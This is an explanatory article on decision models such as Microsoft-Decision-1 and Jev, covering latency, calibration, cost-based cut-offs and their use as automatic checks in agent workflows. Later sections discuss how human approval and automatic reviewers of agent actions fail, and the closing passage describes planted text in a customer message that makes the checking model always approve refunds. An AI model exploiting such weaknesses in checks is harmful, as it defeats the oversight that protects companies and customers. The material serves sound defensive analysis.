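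H2O.ai therefore seems right that the chart does not show Microsoft's model is faster. Settling the matter would require running both models on the same type of chip, in the same data centre and with the same requests. H2O-Lightning-4B has open weights, so the company could have done this before making the claim. Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the objection.

The dispute doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-6 Sol. It also doesn't settle whether Microsoft's model is faster than Jev, for which TypeSafe reports times as low as 70 milliseconds.

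### Why 85 and 459 milliseconds are compatible

JevBench's median of 459 milliseconds comes from 124 requests and includes network time. It is more than five times Microsoft's figure, but the two measurements cover different parts of the request process. If the model and the systems immediately around it took 85 milliseconds in both cases, the remaining 374 milliseconds would have been spent on network travel, the connection, Foundry's own checks and any queue.

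The median alone does not show what made up those 374 milliseconds. In September, Benchmark Heaven sent its requests one at a time from a server in Germany. If it used the same server for Microsoft's model and Foundry processed the requests in the United States, distance could explain a large part of the gap. If Foundry processed them in Europe, more of the delay must have come from Microsoft's service. If Benchmark Heaven's requests were longer than Microsoft's, they would also have taken longer to compute.

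Published times for Jev vary in much the same way:

| Tester | Jev's response time |
|---|---|
| TypeSafe, mostly from the American West Coast | 70 to 500 ms |
| hev mind, batches of 30 documents | 192 ms |
| Jevals | 440 to 480 ms |
| JevBench, from Germany | 650 ms |

The testers used different requests, so distance is only part of the reason. Still, 459 milliseconds is ordinary for a decision model accessed over the internet. It is also less than JevBench measured for Jev, though where each company's servers are could account for that.

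Network delay also shrinks Microsoft's lead over language models. If the same 374 milliseconds applied to GPT-6 Sol, the ratio would be:

$$\frac{2{,}975+374}{85+374}\approx7.3$$

A customer in that position would get answers about seven times faster than from GPT-6 Sol, instead of 35 times. Each answer would still arrive almost three seconds sooner.

### Twenty decisions in a row

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that makes 20 decisions in a row. At 85 milliseconds each, the decisions take 1.7 seconds in total. At 459 milliseconds each, they take 9.2 seconds. With GPT-6 Sol, at about three seconds each, they would take about a minute.

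Someone talking to a voice assistant would easily notice the difference between 1.7 and 9.2 seconds, but it would hardly matter in an agent that works overnight. It also matters less when the steps between decisions are slow, as in Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026), an employee's personal experiment with a service that gives agents access to a company's mail, files and calendars. Measured from Singapore, the tool that reads a single record took about one second, and the tool that writes a full answer took 22 to 34 seconds. A 459-millisecond decision adds almost half to the first tool's time, but only 1% to 2% to the second's.

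Choosing the right tool saved far more time than a faster decision could. The question "Who is my manager?" took 20 to 25 seconds to answer with the slow tool and 1.3 seconds with the fast one, and both gave the same answer. A wrong choice on such a question wastes about 20 seconds, which is more than 50 times the difference between 85 and 459 milliseconds. A model that decided in 85 milliseconds would therefore lose its whole speed advantage over one that took 459 if it made one more such mistake in every 50 decisions.

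Developers can also make an agent wait less often by combining questions about the same state in one request. If the 20 decisions form five groups of four, and decisions depend only on those in other groups, the agent sends five requests and waits about 2.3 seconds at 459 milliseconds each. Sometimes a program can ask a follow-up question in advance, such as which database to search if the message is a refund request, and ignore the answer if it isn't needed. This uses a few extra tokens but saves a round trip.

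### Which figure to expect

A developer who calls the model over the internet should expect about half a second per decision. Kim and Qardahji report a similar figure, 0.59 seconds per grading, from Microsoft's own later test of the model as a grader. A time near 85 milliseconds is realistic only if the application runs in the same cloud region as the model, keeps its connection open, sends fairly short requests and spends little time waiting in a queue.

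Even an application in the same region as its Foundry account could send its requests some distance, because neither the "Global Standard" nor the "Data Zone Standard" deployment restricts processing to a single region.

A median also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. Fronset's *How Long Will This Take?* (2026) examined 699,136 calls to AI models and found a median of 5.0 seconds, but one call in ten took at least 51 seconds. Response times for decision models probably vary much less, because these models don't write replies of unpredictable length. In JevBench's September test, 95% of Jev's answers arrived within 720 milliseconds, close to the median of 650. But that test sent one request at a time, and response times may vary more in a busy application. If two of the 20 decisions took two seconds each and the rest took 459 milliseconds, the total would rise from 9.2 to 12.3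 seconds.

Response times can also change after launch. By February 2026, Purohit had used one of OpenAI's smaller language models through Microsoft's cloud for eight months, and over the last couple of months the wait for the first token had risen from under half a second to between 0.8 and 1.9 seconds. A developer with a strict time limit should therefore test from the server that will run the application, at its busiest hour, and keep recording the times afterwards. The program also needs a rule for decisions that arrive too late, such as passing the case to a person.

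## Whether the probabilities can be trusted, and how to set a cut-off

Microsoft's model came third for calibration in the company's own comparison, with a score of 92.2, according to Park.

A calibration score out of 100 has no standard definition, but it is usually 100 minus some measure of error. If Microsoft subtracted the expected calibration error in percentage points, the model's probabilities were off by 7.8 points on average. An error that large would matter a great deal in a program that acts on its own only when the probability is above 0.95.

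The average can also hide larger errors on individual tasks. If Microsoft pooled the answers from all 36 benchmarks before measuring the error, overconfidence on one benchmark would have cancelled underconfidence on another. This happened with Jev. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) reports an error of 0.028 when 279,925 answers to choice questions from 22 datasets were pooled. The error was 0.074 when it was measured on each dataset separately and then averaged, this time over 33 datasets that also included yes/no questions.

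A developer's own test may also be easier than a customer's work. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which describes a family of open decision models, reports that when its two-billion-parameter model gave an answer a probability of at least 0.9, the answer was wrong 4.2% of the time on the developers' full test set and 7.7% of the time on four outside test sets. Up to 31% of the questions in the full set followed the same templates as the training data.

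### An outside test in November

*MMDM* (Shen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 decision models, including Microsoft's October model, on 5,448 questions, many of them newly written. It compared the calibration of five of the models on 3,537 questions with a single right answer. Microsoft's model had the largest calibration error, and Jev and a newer version of Perplexity's Decider had the smallest.

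Microsoft's model was overconfident across much of the range from moderate to high probabilities. Overconfidence is most harmful there, because programs act on high probabilities without human involvement.

A further 703 questions had no single right answer, only known chances. In one example, eight of nine records are complete and one lacks a stamp. Somebody draws three at random, and the draw gets 4 points if all three are complete and 3 points otherwise. The incomplete record turns up a third of the time, so a model should give probabilities of 0.667 to 4 points and 0.333 to 3 points. Shen and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities p and the true ones π with the Brier error:

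$$\text{Brier}=(p_1-\pi_1)^2+(p_2-\pi_2)^2+\dots+(p_K-\pi_K)^2$$

Microsoft's model averaged 0.2795 and Jev 0.1101, where lower is better. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.2051, so Microsoft's probabilities were worse than an even split on these questions. Overconfidence can easily cause this, even when the model favours the right option. If the true chances are 0.7 and 0.3, an even split has an error of 0.08, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an error of 0.17.

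Sixteen of the 28 models, including OpenAI's service and the model that picked the right answer most often, did worse than an even split. Most of the 703 questions ask for a score on a scale and require calculating probabilities, which sorting tickets seldom does, so the calibration error on the ordinary questions is probably the better guide for most customers. Results also vary by question. In the nine-record example, Microsoft's model gave the 4-point outcome a probability of 0.754, much closer to the truth than Jev's 0.310.

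### Working out the cut-off from costs

Suppose a wrong action costs L and asking a person costs c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p)L on average. Acting alone is the cheaper choice when:

$$(1-p)L<c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If a person's check costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $100, the cut-off is 1 − 2/100 = 0.98. If the worst outcome is sending a ticket to the wrong team, and redirecting it costs $5, the cut-off is 0.6. One application can therefore need different cut-offs for different questions, and even for different answers to the same question. If wrongly approving a refund costs $100 and wrongly refusing one costs $10, the program should approve only above 0.98 but could refuse above 0.8.

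The formula assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong 1% of the time, asking costs $2 plus an expected $1 in mistakes, and the first cut-off falls to 0.97.

The more serious assumption is that p is accurate. Suppose that answers marked 0.98 are right only 90% of the time. Acting on one of them then costs $10 on average, while asking costs $2. The program would lose an average of $8 each time it acted on such an answer instead of asking, and no one could tell from the model's output.

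High cut-offs are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that answers above the cut-off are right at least 98% of the time, a developer would need to check 149 of them and find no mistakes, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If one were wrong, the developer would need to check more.

### Jev on 1,232 banking messages

In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026), a data engineer at Verne, measured how far Jev's probabilities could support such a rule. Islam ran the test on 30 September with messages from the public dataset Banking77. Jev had to assign each message to one of 77 intents, such as a lost card or a failed transfer. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%. The expected calibration error was 0.086.

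Jev gave 41% of its answers a probability of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. Islam concludes that the top of the scale held up and the middle did not. With the costs used above, however, even the top is not quite good enough:

| Cost of a wrong action | Cut-off | Jev's stated probability | Share right | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking |
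|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 97.5% | $2.50 | $2 |
| $5 | 0.60 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 44% | $2.80 | $2 |

Under the formula, the program should act in both rows, but asking would have been cheaper. In the first row the difference is small and based on only about 13 mistakes in roughly 500 answers, so the true share of correct answers could well be above 98%. The second row is much further off, because answers with a true 65% chance of being right would have cost only $1.75 each.

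Islam recommends choosing the cut-off from results on one's own labelled messages instead of assuming the stated probability is accurate. For a target of 95% correct, between 58% and 60% of the messages could go without human review. That target suits a company for which having a person check a message costs $2 and a mistake costs $40.

In 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0. No cut-off can recover the correct intent in these cases, and neither can trying Jev's second choice. How often zeros occur may depend on the kind of question. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on Jev, cites a study that found none in 2.4 million answers. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which limits how high a useful cut-off can be. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a check costs $2, the cut-off is 0.998, and only a returned probability of 1.00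 exceeds it.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts the temperature T in the softmax:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_2/T}+\dots+e^{z_n/T}}$$

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Customers of Microsoft or TypeSafe receive only the finished probabilities, but they can do the same thing by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling:

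$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{p_1^{1/T}+p_2^{1/T}+\dots+p_n^{1/T}}$$

With T = 1.5, the help-desk ticket's probabilities change from 0.91 to 0.79 for billing, from 0.06 to 0.13 for engineering and from 0.03 to 0.08 for support. A company with a cut-off of 0.9 would now send the ticket to a person.

To find T, the developer tries different values on examples with known answers. For each value, the developer averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is the standard criterion described in the post *confidence calibration*. The developer keeps the T with the lowest average and then checks it on other examples.

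Islam fitted T on 50 labelled messages and measured the error on the rest, repeating this with 50 different random splits. The median error fell by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it fell to 0.058, so the extra 350 labels made little difference. Fifty labels are enough, even with 77 intents, because the method estimates only one number.

For the same reason, the method never changes the order of the options, so Jev's accuracy stays at 79.5%. It also leaves a probability of zero at zero, so an answer at 1.00 stays there if all the others are zero, unless the developer first replaces the zeros with a small positive number.

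Results on other tasks are similar. Rafe and Das found errors for Jev that ranged from 0.032 on customer requests to 0.365 on the worst of their social-science tasks. When they fitted a separate temperature for each task, the errors ranged from 0.032 to 0.084. This is a large improvement for little work, but an error of 0.084 is still too big for a cut-off of 0.98. A developer who uses Microsoft's model would also have to fit a new temperature, because the ones fitted for Jev correct Jev's errors.

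### Why a cut-off of 0.5 can fail

In their guide, Saha and Hamel Husain give an example of how the usual cut-off of 0.5 for yes/no questions can go wrong. A model scores every log with a failure at 0.40 and every log without one at 0.10. A cut-off of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but a cut-off of 0.5 misses every failure.

Costs are another reason to avoid a cut-off of 0.5. If reviewing a log costs $2 and missing a failure costs $100, a person should review every log with more than a 2% chance of failure. A cut-off of 0.5 would be right only if a missed failure cost twice as much as a review.

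When nobody can put a price on the mistakes, testers often use two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged logs that really contain a failure, and recall is the share of all failures that the model flags. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Saha and Husain compare this to a criminal trial, where precision matters more because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and to cancer screening, where recall matters more. F1 combines the two:

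$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if both are high. In an invented set of 100 logs, 40 contain a failure:

| Cut-off | Logs flagged | Real failures among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 45% | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 33 | 87% | 83% | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 34 | 76% | 85% | 0.80 |

Only the cut-off of 0.4 meets the 80% minimum for both measures that Saha and Husain set in their test on 100 rental-agent logs.

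Microsoft's model was not among the six tested. Tuning the cut-off for F1 helped Liquid AI's standard d1 and the smaller Clef most, but both stayed below the minimum. The three models that could meet the minimum gained less. A better cut-off therefore can't compensate when a model gives good and bad logs similar scores.

Saha and Husain recommend choosing the cut-off on one part of the logs and testing it on the rest, because a cut-off will look too good on the examples used to choose it. They suggest splitting the logs into five parts, choosing the cut-off on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test part once. With 100 logs, each test part has only 20, so one or two logs can noticeably change the result.

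Tuning the cut-off does not make the scores accurate probabilities. In the example with scores of 0.40 and 0.10, the tuned cut-off works perfectly even though all the logs that score 0.40 contain a failure, rather than 40% of them. Saha and Husain treat calibration as a further step that makes the scores more useful as estimates of confidence. A company needs calibration to calculate a cut-off from costs, or to update the cut-off without retuning when those costs change.

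A tuned cut-off can, however, reveal a calibration problem. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off with the best F1 is half of that F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this cut-off should never be above 0.5. When Deußer and colleagues tuned cut-offs for Jev on 28 emotion labels, the median was 0.86. If they tuned for F1, Jev's probabilities of yes must have been far too high. They were also too high elsewhere in the study, averaging 20.9% on sets of questions about many labels, most of them rare, when the label applied only 4.1% of the time.

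Fitting a cut-off on very few examples can make results worse. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, found large gains from a fitted cut-off on some benchmarks, mostly ones where Jev ranked the cases well but scored them all low. On the benchmarks with validated labels, the default cut-off of 0.5 did at least as well as a fitted one (0.721 against 0.694), and a cut-off fitted on ten labels did slightly worse than the default.

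### Why calibration on one task may not carry over

The temperature that improved Jev on banking messages would make it worse on some other work. Islam cites an audit in which Rafe and Das applied Jev to Texas police reports of road crashes and found it underconfident. Correcting that would take a temperature of roughly 0.6, while the banking messages needed a temperature above 1. Jev was far too confident when somebody asked it to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose the number one every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time.

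Molas argues that no training method could have prevented this, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which uses Jev to repeat seven studies from political science, makes the same point. The argument is easiest to see with base rates, meaning how common a yes is before anyone reads the message. If a fraction b of all messages are reports of fraud, and the wording of one message is r times as common in fraud reports as in other messages, the probability p that it reports fraud follows from:

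$$\frac{p}{1-p}=r\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If r is 16, p is 80% at a company where 20% of messages report fraud, and 25% at one where 2% do. If both companies send the same message with the same question, the model will return the same number to both. The model can't be right for both unless each request includes how common fraud reports are at that company and the model properly accounts for it.

The results in *Just Ask Jev* fit this explanation. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 when pooled over all the benchmarks, but the median error within a single benchmark was 0.168. Small samples account for some of the difference, since even perfectly calibrated answers would have had a median error of 0.074. Jev still ranked the cases well within each benchmark, but its average probability typically differed from the true share of positive cases by 12.5 percentage points. A standard method for estimating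 the base rate without labels made Jev's decisions worse.

Temperature scaling can't correct such an error in a yes/no question, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 where it is. Platt scaling can, because it adds a second number, k, that shifts all the probabilities up or down:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+k$$

Here p is the model's probability and q is the corrected probability. Setting k to zero gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. With a = 1 and k = −2.5, the 80% that is right for the first company becomes the 25% that is right for the second.

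Zhuang and colleagues tested how well such a correction works on new data. They asked Jev whether passages answered a search query and compared its probabilities with the judgments of human assessors. Only 66% of the query-passage pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 in a 2021 test were relevant. They then fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 pairs from a 2019 test and applied it unchanged to the 2021 pairs, which came from a new collection of texts. The calibration error fell from 0.211 to 0.100.

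On four collections about other subjects, the same correction raised Jev's average error from 0.175 to 0.206. These collections also used a looser definition of relevance, which may explain part of the increase. A customer can run into the same problem by reusing last year's correction after the company changes what counts as an urgent ticket.

Rewording the question has a similar effect. When Zhuang and colleagues switched from a detailed question with four levels of relevance to a shorter one with two, Jev's average squared error rose from 0.213 to 0.322. Fitting a separate correction for each question reduced the errors to 0.147 and 0.156, so the shorter question had lost very little information but needed its own correction. It makes sense to settle the wording before labelling the examples.

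The ranking of models by calibration changes from test to test. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, found that the best decision models were better calibrated than every text-writing model they tried. In Benchmark Heaven's September edition of JevBench, however, Jev scored 82.7 for calibration, while the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 97. Duan and colleagues also measured a much smaller calibration error for the open model Intern-Decision-4B (0.015) than for Jev (0.053), but Shen and colleagues found Jev the better calibrated of the two. Microsoft's third place in its own comparison and its last place among five models in November can therefore both be correct, but a customer can't tell from either how often an answer marked 0.98 will be right on their own tickets.

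## Decision scores as control steps in agent workflows

An agent may have to make many decisions to finish one task, each with its own probability cut-off. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription." To resolve this, an agent has to find the payment records, check whether they support the customer's claim, refund the extra charge and write a reply. Suppose the charge is $120. A language model plans the work and writes the reply, a decision model answers short questions along the way, and ordinary code turns each probability into an action. The probabilities below are invented.

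| Point in the workflow | Question | Answer | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Which records should the agent search first? | Payments 0.84, subscriptions 0.13, help articles 0.03 | Searches the payments |
| Checking the information | Do the records settle whether the company charged twice? | Yes 0.35 | Fetches the bank's record and asks again |
| Approving the action | Do the records support a $120 refund? | Yes 0.97 | Holds the refund for a person |
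| Passing the case on | Who should review it? | Billing 0.92, fraud team 0.08 | Sends it to billing |
| Ranking the queue | How urgent is it, from 0 to 3? | 1.4 | Places it below more urgent cases |
| Checking the result | Does the reply promise more than the refund? | Yes 0.80 | Has the language model rewrite it |

### From the first search to the reply

A search in the wrong place wastes a second or two, so the software can follow the top answer. If payments and subscriptions had scored 0.48 and 0.46, it could search both. In a post about testing and training agents, Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the tools its workflow needs, which also shortens the list of options a decision model has to score.

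A workflow can use the same kind of question to choose which language model writes the reply. Suppose a small model costs 0.1 cents per reply, a strong one costs 2 cents, and a bad reply costs 50 cents of staff time. If the strong model never fails, it is worth the extra 1.9 cents whenever the small model has more than a 3.8% chance of failing. But the decision model has to estimate that chance from the ticket alone, which is harder than recognising a billing complaint.

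When the records are incomplete, Microsoft suggests that the agent could proceed, retrieve more context or escalate to a person. The software also needs to limit the number of searches, because a case that keeps scoring 0.35 could otherwise keep the agent searching forever.

Before the decision model scores a refund, code can confirm that the charge belongs to the customer, the amount is right and nobody has already refunded it. Microsoft follows this order in its sales example. One applicant for a building permit had a $3.1 million project and a name similar to an existing customer's, but nobody had verified that they were the same company, so the code required a review whatever the model recommended.

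That leaves a question of judgment, such as whether the customer meant to buy a second subscription for a colleague. If the refund scores a probability of 0.97, issuing it automatically has an expected loss of $3.60, while having a person check it costs $2, so the software asks a person. If the refund had scored 0.05, the software could have blocked it and told the agent to look for another remedy. Nopanen considers checking proposed actions this way and passing uncertain cases to people the most promising uses for agent builders.

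Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, calls such arrangements a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with computer memory, where a machine checks small, fast storage before large, slow storage. Parikh formalises the idea with Chow's classic reject rule, under which a classifier should decline to answer when its confidence is too low given how serious a mistake would be. A case the decision model declines could go first to a language model, and only then to a person.

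Suppose that out of 1,000 refund requests the decision model settles 800, a language model settles 150 at a cent per attempt, and people handle the last 50 at $2 each:

$$0.06+200\times0.01+50\times2=102.06$$

The total is about $102, compared with $2,000 if people handled everything. People handle 5% of the cases but account for 98% of the cost. Halving the decision model's price would therefore save three cents, while a model that sent ten fewer cases to people would save about $20. The total excludes the cost of wrong refunds, which could easily exceed any of these amounts.

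In the reviewer's queue, only the order of the scores matters, so a model that is overconfident about every case can still rank them well. But a complaint with a low score might wait forever if more urgent ones keep arriving. The software can prevent this by adding, say, 0.1 points for each hour a case waits, so a case at 0.4 catches up with a new one at 1.9 after 15 hours.

After the refund, code can confirm that the money went out, and the decision model can check the language model's reply. A failed check usually leads to a rewrite, and each rewrite gives a bad reply another chance to pass. If a bad reply has a 10% chance of passing and the language model writes five bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The program should therefore stop after one or two rewrites and ask a person. Developers can also have the decision model grade whole runs afterwards,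 as Kim and Qardahji propose.

### Future Shock's tests

In October 2026, the newsletter Future Shock tested decision models on ranking, recognising incomplete information, and choosing from flawed lists of options. Zinner compared Jev with Microsoft-Decision-1, Perplexity's Decider and both sizes of Cloudflare's Clef.

The ranking test used 220 stories from the newsletter's files, 79 of which its editors and software had earlier marked as important. Zinner counted how many of the 79 each method placed in the top half. A random order would have placed about 40 there. Decider placed 56 and Jev 49, while two scores that the newsletter's software already produced placed 57 and 64. The score that placed 64 may have used information that the models did not receive.

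A follow-up with 169 stories compared Jev with the newsletter's current scoring rules, which are ordinary code. With 85 places available, the rules found 50 of the 59 important stories and Jev found 39, so Zinner kept the rules. The labels came from the newsletter's own past decisions. This may have favoured rules written for the same newsletter, but most companies would also judge a ranking by their own priorities. Zinner gives these ranking results only for Decider and Jev, so they don't show how well Microsoft's model ranks stories.

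In the test of incomplete information, Clef Flash ranked the cases best but scored all 120 answerable ones below 0.5. Jev scored only 3 of the 120 above 0.5, though it never classified insufficient information as sufficient.

In the refund workflow, a cut-off of 0.5 would make Clef Flash useless for this step. The agent would search until it reached its limit and then pass every case to a person, including those it could have resolved. The company would make no wrong refunds, but it would save no work. Staff might blame the model, though the cut-off would be partly at fault. Zinner chose 0.5 in advance and tried no other value, so the test does not show how well Clef Flash would do with a better cut-off.

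Microsoft's model did well in two further tests, which used lists of options. In the first, Zinner left the right answer off the list and added "none of these", which Microsoft's model, Decider and both Clefs chose every time, even after Zinner reversed the options or gave them unfamiliar labels. In the second, Microsoft's model had to distinguish cases where the right answer was missing from the list from cases where there was too little information to answer, and it got all 12 of each kind right.

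The refund agent would need to make the same distinction. Suppose it proposes either refunding the $120 or refusing, but the customer has two active subscriptions and needs one cancelled. The agent has to propose something else, because another search won't help. If the bank's record is missing, the agent has to search rather than make a new proposal.

These were simple questions with checkable answers. Zinner also wanted to know whether a coding agent makes fewer mistakes when it can check its decisions with a decision model. Testing that would require comparing the agent's results with and without the model, which Zinner has not done.

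### Microsoft's internal trials

Microsoft tried the model in four parts of its own business. Pogorelec gives these results, all of which come from Microsoft:

| Trial | Task | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Sort more than 10,000 comments from surveys, Steam and X into set categories | GPT-6 Sol | Competitive quality, over 14 times faster, one two-hundredth of the cost |
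| Copilot | Assess replies from chatbots and agents | GPT-5.6 Luna | Competitive results, 100 times faster |
| Incident response | Find relevant information during service failures | An unnamed language model | Better and faster, with no figures |
| Discovery | Score experiment results so that research agents can revise their plans | Scores from an unnamed language model | 46 times more consistent, three times faster |

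Microsoft does not appear to have published the data from any of these trials, so outsiders can't check the results or repeat the comparisons.

The Xbox trial has the clearest design, because the task and the competing model are both known. If each comment together with the list of categories came to 500 tokens, sorting 10,000 comments would have cost 21 cents at Microsoft's price and about $42 with GPT-6 Sol. That saving hardly matters for a single study, but it would matter to a company that sorted every new comment as it arrived.

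"Competitive" is too vague a description of the model's accuracy. If Microsoft's model was two percentage points less accurate, it misclassified 200 more comments. These errors would barely change the ranking of players' complaints if they were spread evenly across categories. But if most of them came from one category of 300 comments, such as reports of a rare crash, the researchers might miss the crash.

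It is unclear what counted as a correct assessment for Copilot. People may have graded the same replies, or Microsoft may have measured how often its model agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the second case, the model would have scored well by repeating Luna's mistakes. Smith warns that decision models can inherit errors from the larger models that developers use to train or evaluate them.

The incident-response result is too vague to use, because "better" could mean that the model found the right document in 61% of searches instead of 60%, or in 90% instead of 60%.

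In Discovery, the model steers agents directly, because its score for one experiment helps determine the next. The meaning of the figure of 46 depends on how Microsoft measured consistency. Suppose the language model's scores for the same result typically varied by one point. Microsoft's own model's scores would then vary by 0.02 points if the company compared standard deviations, or by 0.15 if it compared variances, which are squared standard deviations. Either would be a clear improvement for an agent choosing between two experiments with similar results, provided that the scores were also accurate, but Microsoft gave no figure for accuracy.

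Discovery's choices go well beyond scoring. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, the system can decide to keep exploring, change strategy, use a different model or bring in an expert. On Agent's Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the system and its reasoning method, CLIO, did best in the physical sciences, scoring 75.2%, compared with 64.6% in the life sciences and 61.6% in medicine and health. These scores are for the whole system and do not show how much a decision model contributed.

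As Pogorelec describes them, none of the four trials tested whether the model can safely approve an action before an agent takes it, which is the role where a mistake does the most harm.

### How errors build up

If a task requires n decisions, each has a probability p of being right, and the errors are independent, the probability that all are right is:

$$P=p^n$$

If an agent makes 20 decisions per task with 95% accuracy, and errors are independent, it would complete 36% of its tasks without a mistake (0.95²⁰). At 83.5%, the average accuracy of Microsoft-Decision-1 in Microsoft's own comparison, it would complete 3%. It would need 99.5% accuracy per decision to complete 90%.

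The 3% is too pessimistic as a forecast for the refund agent. Choosing where to look for a payment is probably easier than most benchmark questions, and an agent can recover from some mistakes. If it searches the wrong records and finds nothing, it can try others.

The errors are also not independent, because some cases are harder than others at every step. Suppose that 80% of complaints are simple, with 99% accuracy per decision, and 20% are confusing, with 79%. The average is still 95%, but the share of complaints with no mistake is:

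$$0.8\times0.99^{20}+0.2\times0.79^{20}\approx0.66$$

Two thirds of the complaints now go through without a mistake, up from 36%. Nearly all the confusing ones fail, so the company would gain most by spotting them early and passing them to people.

Dependence between decisions can also make the outcome worse. If the agent opens the wrong customer's account, it may make every later decision correctly based on that account's records and still refund the wrong person. The later checks might even give high probabilities, because the records are consistent with one another.

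Microsoft found a related effect when it ran every task in a set of agent tests 20 times. Models ranked differently by average success than by repeated success. For example, one model might always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. The second has the better average, but it has only about a 1% chance of completing any given task 20 times in a row, while the first does so on 70% of the tasks. A company with a fixed set of routine tasks might prefer the first model because its failures are predictable.

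Review changes the calculation. If a share e of decisions is wrong, and a reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those mistakes, the probability of finishing without an uncorrected mistake becomes:

$$P=\left[1-e(1-d)\right]^n$$

| Accuracy per decision | No review | Review catches 50% | Review catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 83.5% | 3% | 18% | 51% |

These gains depend on the reviewer and the agent missing different things. If both rely on the same incomplete record, the reviewer will miss the mistakes that the record caused. Asking a decision model to confirm its own answer adds even less.

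Review also produces false alarms. Suppose an automatic check flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, and a person reviews everything it flags. If each complaint involves 20 decisions at 95% accuracy, the person gets an average of 0.8 justified alarms and 0.95 false ones per complaint. At $2 per review, that costs $3.50, which could be more than having a person handle the complaint from the start.

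It makes more sense to have a person approve actions where a mistake is hard to undo. The agent can repeat a search, but the company may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Microsoft also recommends human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, although it has not measured how much this helps.

### The case for a check on every step

An automatic check before every step costs little. At Microsoft's price, twenty checks of 1,500 tokens each cost about an eighth of a cent, so one $2 human review costs as much as the checks on nearly 1,600 complaints. Running the checks over the internet would add about ten seconds to each complaint, a delay few customers waiting for a refund would notice.

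Human approval is also less reliable than it may seem when the requests are repetitive. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

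*Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands may well be harmless. But when Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them. They may have read the plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model takes the user's place and reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. Some kinds of action skip this review, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on three of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the change as a way to catch more dangerous commands while letting the agent work for longer.

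Anthropic's results come from its own reviewing model, so they can't establish how well Microsoft-Decision-1 would do the same job. They do suggest that it is fairer to compare an automatic check with a tired person clicking "approve" than with a careful expert who has plenty of time.

An automatic check doesn't necessarily eliminate the fatigue, however. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous actions and flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones. The reviewer sees about 11 safe actions for every dangerous one and has good reason to expect the next to be safe too. The other ten dangerous actions go through unreviewed.

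### Missing reasons, planted text and absent reviewers

If the model wrongly approves a refund, the company has a probability but no explanation. *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) illustrates the problem by asking a language model and Jev whether it will rain today. The language model listed the information it needed and what it couldn't know, while Jev returned only an answer. Rao concludes that developers have to do the reasoning in advance, by giving the model all the relevant information. In the refund workflow, somebody has to realise before launch that the bank's record matters, because the model won't request it.

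A language model's written reasons are useful to an auditor, but they can be plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A company that uses a decision model can save each request, the probabilities and the model's version. It can then rerun a disputed case with one sentence removed at a time to find which sentence changed the score. A hundred reruns of a 1,500-token request cost less than a cent. The reruns can locate the cause of a mistake, but they can't give the customer a reason for a refusal.

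Planted text is a harder problem, because the person who wants the refund also writes part of the state. A company can't judge this risk from the model's accuracy on ordinary tickets. If the model wrongly approves 1% of ordinary requests but always approves those containing a certain sentence, anyone who discovers the sentence can get a refund every time.

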